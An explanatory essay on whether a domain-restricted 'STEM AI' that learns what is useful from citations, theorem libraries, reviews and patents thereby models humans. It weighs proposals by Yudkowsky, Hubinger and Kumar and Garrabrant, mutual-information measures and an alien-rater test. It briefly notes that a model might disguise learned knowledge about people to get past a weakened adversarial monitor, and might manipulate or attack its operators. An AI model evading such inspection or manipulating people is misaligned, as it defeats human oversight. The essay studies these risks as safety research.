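# Does learning quality from human judgments give a domain-restricted AI a model of humans?

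## Why an AI that must not model people still needs a sense of what is useful

A domain-restricted AI is an AI whose builders let it reason about one limited subject, such as mathematics or materials, and keep it from reasoning about people. Several AI safety researchers have proposed such systems as a way to get powerful technology from an AI without giving it the knowledge it would need to deceive or manipulate anyone. The restriction is that the AI must contain no human models, or none beyond an allowed level of detail. A human model, taken broadly, is anything inside an AI that represents or predicts people.

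An AI that must not model people could produce endless correct theorems and sound designs, but nearly all of them would be worthless. To find the useful ones, it needs some standard of usefulness, and the richest information about that is in records of what people have valued, such as citations, curated theorem libraries, design reviews, and patents. It is an open question whether an AI could learn from those records and still count as free of human models.

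### Three versions of the restriction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, proposed an early version of this idea, which he called a "behaviorist genie". He used "genie" to mean an advanced AI that pursues a series of limited goals set by its user. According to *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI safety, this kind of genie cannot model minds in more detail than some whitelisted class of models allows. The ban covers human minds, the minds of other AIs and, in part, the system's own. The AI would still understand matter and technology extremely well, and Yudkowsky thought it plausible that this would be enough for some world-changing achievements. He sketched two ways to build one. In the first, the AI detects when a problem is about to become one about minds and handles it with an allowed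 kind of model. In the second, the builders use only known algorithms and shape them so that the system never has much ability to model people.

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argued for the restriction more generally and more cautiously. They observed that most safety research had AI systems learn what people want from what people say, do and approve of, and they asked for more work on systems that don't learn this way. They distinguished our actual preferences, which are what we would want on reflection, from our procedures for evaluating preferences, which are stand-ins such as approval or what looks good to someone with little time to think. They counted human models among the stand-ins. Their example is a highly accurate machine-learning model of people's yes-or-no approval of described outcomes, which is uncomfortably close to what a system trained on citations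 or reviews would be.

A year later Evan Hubinger, then at the same institute as Yudkowsky, turned the idea into a training method. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) calls it STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The builders train a model purely on abstract problems from those fields, then use transparency tools, which inspect what goes on inside a trained model, to make sure it isn't reasoning about anything outside its sandbox. Hubinger noted that such a model could still create other models that reason about things outside the sandbox.

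Kumar and Garrabrant's first reason for the restriction is that it preserves the independent audit, a human check of an AI's output that nothing in how the AI was made has prepared it to pass. They also worry about bugs, since a malfunctioning AI can do worse things to people if it has a detailed model of them than if it knows only about puzzles. An accurate enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, a possibility they discuss under Nick Bostrom's term "mind crime". And because people pursue goals, a system that models them is more likely to develop goal-pursuing parts of its own, though they think the increase is small. Arbital lists two more hoped-for benefits, keeping the AI from modelling distant superintelligences and making self-improvement less accessible to it.

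The proposers acknowledge that forbidding an AI to model people would greatly limit its usefulness. Yudkowsky's Arbital entry calls the ban "a very severe restriction" because it rules out obvious ways of teaching an AI what its users value. Hubinger notes that a STEM AI could not help make later AI systems safe, since that work requires thinking about humans, so it might leave the world with stronger technology and no better understanding of safety. A commenter on the Arbital entry would find it shocking if anyone accepted so large a loss of usefulness for safety, and doubted that the ban would improve safety, arguing that a system that becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people already has something deeply wrong with it.

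The usual reply to the objection that restricting an AI's domain gives up too much is to list what the AI could still do. Hubinger mentions protein folding, nanotechnology and cures for major illnesses, and suggests that the economic gains could exceed those from any other form of advanced AI. The gains from protein folding, for example, depend on the AI working on proteins somebody needs.

### The selection problem

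A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before. It can establish that a theorem is true, but not whether it matters. Truth alone can't serve as a guide because true theorems are far too easy to produce. From any theorem P, you can derive "P or Q" for every statement Q. A system that earned a point for each new theorem could earn points forever by adding pairs of numbers.

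Engineers have a similar tool in simulation. A program can compute that a steel bracket carries its load with a margin to spare, and it can do the same for a million variants with bolt holes that nobody will ever use.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that a system that models humans draws directly on a source of information about useful behaviour, namely human preferences. Without it, they find it unclear how anyone could specify the desired behaviour, and nothing else, in a complex domain. They do not see how to get to a good future even if someone completely solved theorem proving, or manufacturing with atomic precision, without human models.

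OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, dated October 6, 2026, announced a broad range of new results from one of the company's unreleased models. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, which anyone can pay to use. The collection held 722 manuscripts in 372 families, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A family can contain a main result along with its consequences, companion arguments and alternative proofs. OpenAI had posed the model roughly 4,000 problems. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI kept this model from learning about people, so it is not a domain-restricted AI, but it shows where judgments of worth come in once correct mathematics takes little computing power to produce.

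Formal checking helps confirm that a proof is logically consistent, but it cannot establish that the result is new or that the question was important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out. OpenAI supplied many of its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. At release, 127 of the solved problems had such proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Techno-Science later put the share of main results with a formal version at about 42 per cent, and reported that OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen others.

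Even the checking depends on human judgment at one point. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math*, a review written four days after the release, that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A computer can verify a proof even if it proves the wrong statement, and only someone who knows what mathematicians were asking can tell whether the statement is the right one.

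So people judged what was worth knowing, both before the model began and after it finished. A list of open research problems is already a list of things that somebody wanted to know. Chip.pl's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026) reports that OpenAI employees then picked out the results they considered especially important and grouped them into families. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* likewise reports that the company published what it judged significant enough. Other accounts treat the 372 simply as the number of problems that the model solved. Leech and colleagues do this when they note that 372 out of 4,000 is well below the 45 per cent success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. If the staff did filter for importance, the two figures measure different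 things and the gap needs no further explanation.

The most celebrated manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. It claims to exclude zeros from a whole strip where earlier work had excluded only a narrowing sliver. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that this would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal", the highest honour in mathematics. Leech and colleagues rate the paper's significance and practical use separately. They consider its significance unprecedented if the proof is right, but its practical use nil, because the algorithms it would improve already have fast versions that work well enough.

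The same theorem can therefore be worth more for one purpose than for another. Judging its usefulness requires some answer about what it is useful for, and neither the proof nor the checker contains that answer.

AI systems already make some of these judgments. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the claimed results on a list of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, and mention in passing that AI systems drew up the ranking. Those systems presumably learned what is important from what mathematicians have written, though Leech and colleagues do not discuss this.

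### How a judge steers a generator

The obvious way to automate selection is to learn it from valuation records. A valuation record is a stored trace of people judging something important or good, and a single judgment in it is a verdict. Four kinds matter most for mathematics, science and engineering. The verdicts below are invented, but ordinary:

- **Citations.** Of two papers on the same question from the same year, later authors cite one three hundred times and the other four times.
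- **Theorem libraries.** The maintainers of a shared library accept a general lemma about continuous functions and turn away a special case of it.
- **Design reviews.** A panel of engineers sends a pump back for redesign because a mechanic could not reach the seal to replace it.
- **Patents.** An examiner grants a patent on a new battery membrane and refuses a rival application as obvious.

Software, as well as people, can decide what enters a library of formalized mathematics. Reservoir, a directory of software packages for Lean, lists a collection whose description contrasts it with Mathlib, the main community library. Mathlib relies on "high-bar human review", while the newer collection relies on automatic style checks and a language model's judgment so that it can grow faster. The listing gives the collection's size as 129 projects and about 900,000 lines of code.

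A judge is a trained model that scores or ranks outputs by predicted quality, and the people whose verdicts it learns from are its raters. Suppose the verdicts come in pairs, like the two papers above. The judge reads each paper and assigns it a number, s(A) for the first and s(B) for the second. A standard formula turns the difference into a predicted probability that the raters preferred A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

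If two items have equal scores, the judge gives each a probability of one half of being preferred. A lead of two points raises that probability to about 88 per cent. At the start of training, the scores and predictions are more or less random. For each recorded verdict, the training procedure slightly adjusts the judge's internal parameters so that the preferred item scores higher and the other lower. After many thousands of verdicts, the judge predicts most of them correctly. If training has gone well, it also predicts verdicts it has never seen, including the one raters would give on a theorem nobody has read yet. The procedure is much the same for yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether to grant a patent, except that the judge estimates the probability of a yes.

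A generator comes up with the theorems, designs or ideas, and the judge can steer it in several ways. The simplest is filtering. For example, the generator makes ten thousand theorems, a proof checker throws out the false ones, the judge ranks the rest, and people read the top twenty. The judge can also guide the search as it runs, by scoring half-finished lines of work so that the generator works mainly on the promising ones. The two are most closely linked when the judge's score serves as a reward in training, which changes the generator itself until it tends to produce things the judge scores highly.

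How closely the judge and the generator are coupled affects the restriction. If the judge only filters the generator's outputs, whatever it has learned about people stays in the judge. If its score is used as a reward to train the generator, some of what it has learned can pass into the generator, including any rater habits it has absorbed. These habits are influences on people's verdicts other than quality, such as fashion, prestige or familiarity.

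Hubinger's overview of eleven proposals lists STEM AI sixth and what he calls narrow reward modelling seventh. Narrow reward modelling trains a reward model on human feedback and, together with it, an agent that pursues the reward. This report calls the reward model a judge and the agent a generator. Hubinger's version uses feedback that people give on the agent's behaviour during training, whereas a valuation record would supply verdicts that people gave long ago for their own purposes. A STEM AI that had to find worthwhile problems for itself might use the seventh proposal's reward model, but it is not obvious that it would still be a STEM AI if it did.

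### The argument that the restriction forbids learned usefulness

The worry can be put as an argument with four premises.

1. Useful output needs a criterion of worth.
2. Nobody can write that criterion down in full, so the AI has to learn it from valuation records.
3. Learning to predict human verdicts is modelling humans.
4. The restriction forbids modelling humans.

The restriction on modeling people therefore forbids learned judgments of usefulness. A domain-restricted AI would then have to either do without a sense of what is useful or break the restriction.

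Useful output needs a criterion of worth, which people can apply by posing the problems and picking among the answers, roughly as OpenAI's staff did. The AI then has nothing to learn about usefulness. But people can judge only so much output. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the mathematicians advising OpenAI described the release as the start of a process, since people still need time to understand the work and fit it into what they know. That release contained 722 manuscripts, and a system that ran for a year and chose its own questions might produce millions.

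One can also dispute the claim that the criterion must be learned, because some signs of worth may be computable from the thing itself, with no human verdict as input. Such human-free measures might include how much shorter a new lemma makes the existing proofs, or how much weight a beam carries for its mass. Kumar and Garrabrant say that their position calls for something like this, a way to turn useful tasks into well-specified tasks that do not depend on humans, using either people or systems that do not model people to do the conversion. They also acknowledge that explicit specifications are fragile and usually leave out things that people care about. How far human-free measures can go is partly an empirical question.

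The argument depends most on the premise that predicting verdicts amounts to modelling humans, which is also the most contested premise. Kumar and Garrabrant's own example supports it, because if a predictor of human approval is a human model, then a predictor of mathematicians' approval of theorems seems to be one too, on a narrower subject. One objection is that a verdict depends on the thing judged as well as on the person judging. A program could accurately predict which of two stones people will call heavier by knowing the stones' weights and almost nothing about people. Perhaps a judge of theorems could likewise rely on generality, depth and number of consequences. Or it may need more than these, because people cite papers partly because of fashion and prestige, and the judge would gain accuracy by learning those too. The conclusion also follows only if "modelling humans" means the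 same thing in this premise, the third, as in the fourth, which states the restriction.

On the fourth premise, the three proposals differ in what they forbid. Hubinger's is the strictest as written, since the model should not think about anything outside its sandbox. Yudkowsky's exempts a whitelisted class of models, and a judge might conceivably qualify. Kumar and Garrabrant impose no ban. They describe their arguments as not decisive, and treat whether to use human models as a choice to make early in a design and then stick to. To the extent that human modelling is a bad idea, they think it best not to do it at all.

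They also admit that even seemingly independent tasks leak a little information about the people who set them, which fits poorly with that last position. A city's transit system is for people to use, so it is hard to specify the task without any modelling of people. Abstract puzzles contain traces of their designers, and more so when somebody has tuned them to encode a problem that people care about. OpenAI's 4,000 problems would be full of such traces. If the restriction forbids all information about people, it rules out the list of problems as well as the judge, and a domain-restricted AI could not begin work. If it allows some leakage, somebody has to decide how much, and a valuation record very likely leaks much more than a puzzle does because it is made of people's opinions.

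## What counts as a model of humans

Whether the restriction forbids learned usefulness depends on what "modelling humans" means, and researchers use the phrase for at least five properties that a system can have. From weak to strong, a system models humans in

- the *information* sense if it contains anything that would be different had people been different;
- the *prediction* sense if its outputs match the verdicts people would give on new cases in one domain;
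- the *rater* sense if some quantity inside it stands for the raters (what they know, what they like, how much status they have) and affects its output;
- the *psychology* sense if it represents how people form their beliefs, well enough to predict them outside that domain;
- the *influence* sense if it can choose its outputs for their effect on people.

A system with the stronger properties usually has the weaker ones too, but not always. For example, an advertising program that shows two slogans at random and keeps whichever gets more clicks has some influence over people but represents almost nothing about their psychology.

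Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, debated the restriction with Garrabrant in February 2021. He preferred to rate the amount of human modelling on a scale from 0 to 10, because he thought treating it as a yes-or-no question leads to too many mistakes. Each of the five senses can be a matter of degree, but a single scale can't cover them all. For example, a list of citation counts can store the choices of a million authors without predicting anything.

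Five systems help distinguish the senses of "model of humans". The simplest is a table of papers with the number of later papers citing each. The next two are chess programs. One starts with only the rules and improves by playing against itself, while the other learns from human games to pick the move a person would have picked. The fourth, a citation judge, predicts which of two papers later authors will cite more. The fifth, a persuasion system, talks with people on many subjects and learns to persuade them of whatever view its operator assigns.

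| | Information | Prediction | Rater | Psychology | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of citation counts | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Chess program, self-play | a little | partly, by coincidence | no | no | no |
| Chess program, human games | yes | yes | possibly | very unlikely | only if it sets traps for people |
| Citation judge | yes | yes | open | open | not on its own |
| Persuasion system | yes | yes | very likely | very likely | yes |

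### Information that depends on people

The standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another is mutual information. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If X can take several values, each with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X, on average:

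I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent.

Suppose mathematicians prefer general theorems in half of the possible worlds and concrete theorems in the other half, and don't otherwise differ between worlds. Before seeing any evidence, you have one bit of uncertainty about their taste. A judge trained on their verdicts carries one bit of information about them if its rankings always reveal that taste. If noisy training makes its rankings point to the right taste only 90 per cent of the time, it carries about 0.53 bits. A judge that ignores the verdicts carries no information about the mathematicians.

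Garrabrant brought up mutual information while imagining inspectors who can see only some features of an AI's internals. He guessed that they might be able to establish, at most, whether the system shares mutual information with the humans. In the discussion that followed, Donald Hobson thought this was too low a bar. Garrabrant replied that he had never meant it as the measure of whether a system models humans, only as something close in spirit to what inspectors could look for.

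Carrying information about people is a low standard, because almost anything near them meets it. When light reflected off a person warms a wall, the wall's temperature briefly carries information about where the person stood. The self-play chess program also meets the standard, because people chose the 64-square board and the knight's move, and if their tastes in games had been different, the programmers would have given it different rules. Any AI that observes human artifacts picks up more than this. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, points out that artifacts reveal something about how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them.

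Mutual information can also appear when the machine has learned nothing from people. For example, the results of a program that simulates bridges from the laws of mechanics share mutual information with civil engineers' opinions about bridges, because both depend on how strong steel is. Someone who doesn't know how strong steel is could use the simulator's results to make a better guess at the engineers' opinions.

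Hobson's amendment deals with this case. He suggested something closer to mutual information conditional on physics and other background facts. If Z stands for those facts, the quantity becomes

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

Once Z includes the strength of steel, the simulator adds nothing to what you know about the engineers, so its score drops to zero. A judge that had learned the engineers' tendency to overrate steel would still have a positive score. This way of scoring is much closer to what a restriction on human models should measure.

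But the amended score depends on which facts go into Z, and nobody has specified them. Adding a fact can even raise the score. In a simple example from cryptography, someone disguises a secret string of bits A by combining it with a random key B. The result, C, has a 1 wherever A and B differ. C alone carries no information about A, but anyone who also has B can recover A completely. A system could therefore look unrelated to people until the inspector's background facts included the key.

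Putting too much into Z causes a different failure. If the background facts fix everything about what people are like, the system has no uncertainty about people left to reduce, so every system scores zero, even one that runs a perfect simulation of your neighbour. Hobson was not very worried about this kind of problem. He said that a good deal of quantum noise went into shaping human psychology, so he thought conventional mutual information would be good enough. Garrabrant replied that this quantity is intractable to calculate for a real system. Charlie Steiner, another participant, added that it needs an underlying probability distribution, and Garrabrant agreed.

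Garrabrant suspects that the right concept doesn't exist yet. He called it "logical mutual information" and said that nobody knows what it means. He gave no example, but two programs that calculate the digits of pi by different methods suggest why the concept might be useful. The programs have something in common, yet the ordinary mutual information between their outputs is zero, because the digits are fixed and there is no uncertainty to reduce. A theorem judge and a mathematician may overlap in the same way, since both respond to which lemmas have many consequences, and logic determines which ones do. Measuring how much the judge has learned about the mathematician in particular would require subtracting the mathematics they share, and ordinary probability theory gives real inspectors, with their limited abilities, no good way to do that.

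Even with the right formula, someone would have to measure the quantity in a trained system. *policy restrictions and secret keeping ai* describes an AI whose actions have no mutual information with some secret, such as a computer password. Passwords are convenient because you can draw a new one for every training run and see whether the AI's behaviour changes with it.

A comment under Christiano's post explains why that won't work for facts about humanity. In these designs, a second model, the adversary, tries to extract the secret from the first model's intermediate calculations, while training pushes the first model to make the adversary fail. The test is informative only if the adversary doesn't already know the secret. Facts about humans are fixed, and nobody can repeat the training process in worlds where humans are different. The designers could instead train the adversary to answer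 questions about humans, but then it may learn the answers on its own. If they limit its training time or computing power to prevent this, the first model may be able to disguise what it has learned just well enough to get past the weakened adversary.

### Shah's argument from bits

In his earlier comments on Kumar and Garrabrant's essay, Shah argued that a useful system cannot avoid using information about people. A system could behave in an enormous number of ways, and somebody has to select the one we want. Each bit of information about the desired behaviour halves the remaining possibilities, so picking one theorem out of a million takes about twenty bits. Even a general instruction to prefer low-impact plans, other things being equal, supplies a few bits.

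On this view, the most useful AI is the one that gets the most information about what humans want and interprets it correctly. Shah adds that an AI with a good idea of the desired behaviour already understands humans very well, and so can model them, though perhaps only implicitly. He concludes that avoiding human models necessarily reduces performance a lot. He illustrates the gap by contrasting Siri, Apple's voice assistant, which he took to be mostly hand-written rules, with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

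The argument is convincing for the information sense. If people had wanted something different, the right behaviour would have been different, so a system that reliably does the right thing must contain something that depends on what people want. That dependence could have come from the builders' choice of task as easily as from training.

But a system can have bits about what people want without understanding people. A thermostat with 32 settings holds up to five bits about how warm the occupants like their rooms, but it has no model of their psychology. The twenty bits that pick out a theorem might come from a mathematician who answered twenty yes-or-no questions about the list. Shah's further step is more plausible for broader jobs. A system that ranks alloys needs only bits about alloys. An assistant like Samantha would need far more bits, about so many parts of life that a general model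 of people might well be the most compact way to hold them.

Shah applied the same reasoning to the independent audit. He wrote that if an AI's output accords with our preferences, the AI has information about those preferences, which is "at least somewhat of a human model". This reading is broad enough to include anything that satisfies someone's preferences.

Another commenter on the essay went further and doubted that any practical set of concepts could be independent of humans. The only exception he offered was quantum field theory, and he was unsure about that. A reply in the same discussion seems right that the restriction is meant to avoid particular hazards, so a notion of "human-independent" that leaves only fundamental physics safe is the wrong one. A restriction in the plain information sense, for example, would forbid the rules of chess.

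The *amount* of information can still matter. Shah thinks that the task affects human modelling more than the source of the feedback does, but during the 2021 conversation he came to accept that the type of feedback matters too. Feedback on results can be largely independent of people, but there may be no neat, human-independent way to give feedback on how the system reached them, in which case the system will learn a good deal about whoever gives it. For a physics task, he guessed that this second type of feedback would multiply the human information by ten, though he admitted making up the number. For marketing, he guessed that it would add one per cent, since the task already involves so much information about people. By the same reasoning, a design review that records objections and reasons probably conveys more about its writers than a citation count conveys about the citing authors.

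### Predicting people's verdicts without representing people

A citation judge models humans in the prediction sense because it is trained only to predict human judgments. The chess program trained on human games does too, if a move counts as the player's verdict on a position. The table of citation counts doesn't, because it has no entries for papers published after it was compiled.

The self-play program is a difficult case for the prediction sense. It has never seen a person play, but it and strong players both search for good moves, so their choices will often coincide. You could use it to predict a grandmaster's next move with far better than random accuracy. If matching people's verdicts were enough to make something a human model, the self-play program would be one, and few people in this debate would accept that. Garrabrant himself offered an AI that plays Go, another board game,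 as an example of a system that doesn't model humans. The reason the predictions succeed seems to matter, and the prediction sense leaves that out.

A predictor of human affairs can also contain very little. One critic of the essay imagined a data scientist named Taylor who works for the local police and wants to predict which crimes detectives will solve. Taylor fits a logistic regression, which multiplies each recorded feature of a crime by a fixed weight and turns the sum into a probability. The critic asked whether anyone would stop the project for coming too close to a system that plans the perfect crime. That question was about danger, but the example is equally relevant to what a predictor contains, because Taylor's uses only a short list of weights to predict an outcome that depends on how detectives think and work.

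Shah expects that an AI trained on human feedback to design better transistors would mainly learn how transistors work, and possibly also how humans think about them. The rest of the argument about judges depends on that second possibility, because a judge could predict engineers' verdicts from facts about transistors alone, or it could also model the engineers.

The rater sense requires a judge to keep track of its raters. A quantity inside the judge that stands for the raters should change when facts about them change, and the judge's scores should change with it. A fixed preference doesn't qualify. If every rater behind a valuation record likes short proofs, training can raise the weight on shortness. The judge then has a human taste built in but no variable for anybody's taste, much as Taylor's formula has no variable for a detective.

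When raters differ from one another, a model can predict their judgments better by representing those differences. A chess program that learns from the games of both beginners and masters will predict moves better if it first estimates how strong the player is, so training favours an internal quantity for playing strength. A citation judge that learns from several fields and decades would similarly benefit from estimating whose verdict it is predicting. Experiments are needed to show how far real citation judges do this. The reasoning suggests that training on a narrow, uniform set of raters does less to favour a representation of them, even though the judge learns their shared habits undiluted.

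Suppressing explicit rater variables may not remove human modelling either. The commenter who doubted that human-free concepts exist also warned that pressure to reduce total human modelling could leave systems that model humans less, but mostly in implicit ways that are hard to understand.

### Predicting people elsewhere, and acting on them

In the psychology sense, a model of humans must predict their behavior beyond the training domain. In an argument with Shah about feedback from humans, Garrabrant usefully distinguished predicting humans in general from predicting them only while they strictly follow some non-humanlike procedure. For example, a pocket calculator can predict the total a careful accountant will write under a column of figures, but not how the accountant will vote.

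The chess program trained on human games is probably in much the same position. It may represent that people overlook long diagonal moves, but hardly anything about what they believe outside chess. The citation judge is harder to classify because it depends on what the judge reads. A paper's equations and reference list offer little material for a general psychology, but the full text shows people explaining, persuading and disagreeing. The judge could learn a great deal from that, even if the task doesn't require it.

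An AI's model of human psychology can also fall anywhere between nonexistent and complete. A reader of the 2021 conversation imagined an AI with a deliberately narrow theory of mind that could follow human social thinking only up to the level of a five-year-old but could solve physical problems of any complexity. Yudkowsky's whitelist of permitted models could in principle include something like that.

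A system has to make choices to influence people. A citation judge on its own makes none, because it only scores papers. A chess program that only imitates people has no goal involving them, but its builders could extend it to look for moves that a human opponent is likely to answer badly, even when better moves are available. It would then choose moves for their effect on a person, though it could affect them only through chess.

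Similarly, when a judge steers a generator, the two together have a model of humans in the influence sense to a small degree, though the judge alone does not. One commenter on Kumar and Garrabrant's essay said the trouble arises when an AI searches for an output that has a specific effect on humans. A generator that looks for the theorem with the highest predicted number of citations is doing that, since citing a theorem is a human response to it. The effect is mild, and neither the judge nor the generator needs any knowledge of psychology to aim for it.

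### Replacing the raters with aliens

If the answer depends on why a judge's predictions succeed, it would help to separate what the judge has learned about theorems from what it has learned about us. Another of Garrabrant's remarks, about iterated distillation and amplification, suggests a way. In this scheme, an AI learns from human experts who break hard problems into easier ones with the help of AI assistants. Garrabrant thought that, done properly, the scheme should work as well or almost as well if well-intentioned aliens replaced all the humans, though he added that he might be wrong. On a physics problem, the experts supply skill at breaking problems down, and that skill doesn't have to be human.

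Garrabrant's remark was about the experts in a training scheme, and this report adapts it into a test for judges. The test imagines aliens who are as good at mathematics as we are and try just as honestly to say which of two theorems is more important, but who have a different history, fashions and famous universities. The aliens judge the same pairs of theorems that human raters have judged. Where the two groups agree, a judge could reach the human verdict without any information specific to humans, so the test uses only the pairs on which they disagree.

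Suppose humans and aliens agree on 80 of 100 pairs, and a judge matches the human verdict on 95. Even if all five of its mistakes fell on the 20 disputed pairs, it sided with humans on at least 15 of them. In general, if humans and aliens agree on a share *a* of the pairs and the judge matches humans on a larger share *c*, then the disputed pairs on which it sides with humans make up at least *c* − *a* of all pairs.

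A judge that matches the human verdict on 80 pairs may contain nothing specific to humans. Those 80 could be the pairs on which humans and the aliens agree, and the judge could match the aliens' verdicts on all the others. Training on the aliens' verdicts alone could produce such a judge.

Luck can account for some scores in between. A judge that gets all 80 shared pairs right and guesses at random on the other 20 will match the human verdict on about 90 pairs on average. A score of 88 is therefore not evidence of human-specific information, even though a judge with that score must have sided with humans on at least eight of those 20 pairs. A score of 95 is evidence, because a judge guessing on the 20 pairs would score 95 or more only about 2 per cent of the time.

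We have no alien raters. The nearest substitute is a second group of people with different training or from a different period, but comparing the two groups can reveal only what one has and the other lacks. We would mistake anything all humans share for something aliens would also approve. This is a milder form of the fixed-fact obstacle, because we can change the raters, but only within one species.

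Even as a thought experiment, the test improves on the information sense but does not establish the rater sense. A judge that sides with humans on disputed pairs has human-specific information, but it could hold that information as a fixed preference for short proofs, with no variable for any rater.

Human-specific information may also be what we want. Hobson objected to Garrabrant that well-intentioned aliens wouldn't understand English. Similarly, in engineering, aliens with tentacles might see no fault in a pump whose seal a human mechanic can't reach, and a judge that sided with the human reviewers would be right for our purposes. The test can't distinguish a real human need like this from a rater habit, because both end up among the disputed pairs.

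A judge could also pass the test and still have learned something worrying, such as what makes agents in general open to manipulation. Raters of any species would share these weaknesses, so swapping the raters wouldn't expose what the judge had learned. For example, the aliens might also defer to confident claims. One participant in the 2021 discussion asked where reasoning about agents in general belongs, since an AI that knew nothing of humans might still try to attack whoever was running it. Garrabrant called such reasoning "already scary, but not as scary".

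### Where the definitions leave the argument

The contested premise was that learning to predict human verdicts is modelling humans. This is true by definition in the prediction sense, and also in the plain information sense, because raters with other tastes would have produced a different judge. With Hobson's amendment, the premise depends on evidence. If raters had responded only to the mathematics, we could learn nothing about them from their verdicts once the background facts included the mathematics. The premise also depends on evidence in the rater, psychology and influence senses, because a judge can match verdicts without having any of the properties those three senses require.

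The argument also works only if "human model" has the same sense in the restriction as in the premise. Kumar and Garrabrant's approval predictor is a human model in the prediction sense, and so is a citation judge, but Kumar and Garrabrant don't ban anything. Yudkowsky's rule concerns how much detail a system uses in modelling minds, which fits the rater and psychology senses better. A judge with a fixed preference for short proofs doesn't seem to be modelling a mind. Hubinger's inspectors would look for reasoning about things outside the sandbox, and a fixed preference is hard to describe as reasoning about anybody. So the premise is trivially true in the prediction sense, but that sense comes from the proposal without a ban. Under Yudkowsky's and Hubinger's stricter proposals, someone has to find out what the judge contains.

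One could reply that a ban should use a broad sense of "model of humans" to be safe, and Garrabrant has given a reason. By 2021 his main worry was whether researchers could inspect what an AI is thinking about. He thought that after perhaps twenty years of work, they might be able to distinguish an AI that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about humans. He had no hope that they could distinguish harmless thinking about humans from an attempt to manipulate people. If he is right, the ban has to cover all reasoning about people, and it would rule out even a harmless judge that keeps track of its raters.

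That argument supports forbidding models of humans down to the rater sense, because inspectors might find a quantity that represents the raters. It doesn't support forbidding a fixed taste, which involves no thinking about humans for an inspector to catch. Whether a learned judge breaks a restriction drawn at the rater sense depends on how much it must track its raters to be accurate. That depends on how much of their verdicts comes from the thing they were judging.

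## Separating quality from the habits of the people who judged it

To separate the thing judged from the people judging it, treat a verdict as a score, and write the score that a rater gives to item x as

v(x) = q(x) + b(x) + noise

Here q(x) is the quality of x, and b(x) is the effect of the rater habits that a whole community shares. The noise is whatever varies from one rater or one day to the next, and it averages out to zero. *Thoughts on Human Models* makes a similar distinction between actual preferences and stand-ins for them.

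A judge trained on enough verdicts learns the sum q + b. Averaging reduces the noise. If single scores typically fall about 3 points from their mean, the average of 100 scores will be off by about 0.3, and the average of 10,000 by about 0.03. But averaging doesn't reduce b, because every rater in the community adds it in the same direction.

Suppose theorem A has a quality of 6, and raters add 2 points because its author is famous. Theorem B has a quality of 7, and raters add nothing because its author is unknown. The verdicts average 8 for A and 7 for B, so the judge ranks A first even though B is the better theorem. By the formula for pairs of verdicts given earlier, a one-point lead means the judge predicts that a rater will prefer A about 73 per cent of the time, and this prediction is correct.

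More verdicts will never expose the mistake. Take any function h, add it to the quality and subtract it from the habits, so that q′ = q + h and b′ = b − h. The sum is the same as before, so the new pair fits every verdict as well as the old one. Here are four accounts of the same scores:

| Account of the raters | A (quality + habit) | B (quality + habit) | Better theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| They favour A's famous author | 6 + 2 | 7 + 0 | B |
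| They have no habits | 8 + 0 | 7 + 0 | A |
| They mark down B's unknown author | 8 + 0 | 9 − 2 | B |
| They respond to nothing but habit | 0 + 8 | 0 + 7 | neither |

Someone who has only the verdicts cannot choose between these rows, however many verdicts there are.

### What it takes to correct the judge

One way to correct the judge is to train it on a measure that doesn't depend on human judgments. Suppose the number of existing proofs a theorem shortens is a good guide to its quality, and this count, suitably scaled, is 6 for A and 7 for B. A judge trained on the counts ranks B first without learning anything about the raters. Subtracting the counts from the raters' verdicts would also show that they added 2 points to A, but the judge doesn't need that information to rank the theorems.

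The other way is to model b. The judge estimates that raters add 2 points for fame, then subtracts them. That estimate represents how raters respond to famous names, so the judge is now a human model in the rater sense. The estimate is also hard to get right. Suppose famous mathematicians prove better theorems, by one point on average. Verdicts on their work will then average 3 points higher, one for quality and two for fame. A judge that attributes the whole gap to fame will subtract too much, and it can't divide the 3 points correctly without some prior information about quality.

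The builders could also be the ones who model b, since the restriction doesn't cover them. If they know that fame sways raters, they can remove authors' names before training. Suppose one in four theorems that look like A has a famous author. A judge that can't tell which ones do will score A at 6.5, its quality plus a quarter of the 2 points for fame, so B will score higher. This works only for habits the builders know about, and only if nothing else in the text, such as distinctive notation, identifies the author.

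A second community of raters can help too. Suppose it scores A at 5 and B at 7. Averaged over the two communities, A gets 6.5 and B gets 7, which is the right order. But with equal weights, the average puts B first only if the second community is prejudiced against A. Here it takes 1 point off A, while the first community adds 2. If the second community had no habits at all, it would score A at 6 and B at 7, and the two theorems would tie at an average of 7. If it shared the first community's admiration for A's author, the averages would stay at 8 for A and 7 for B.

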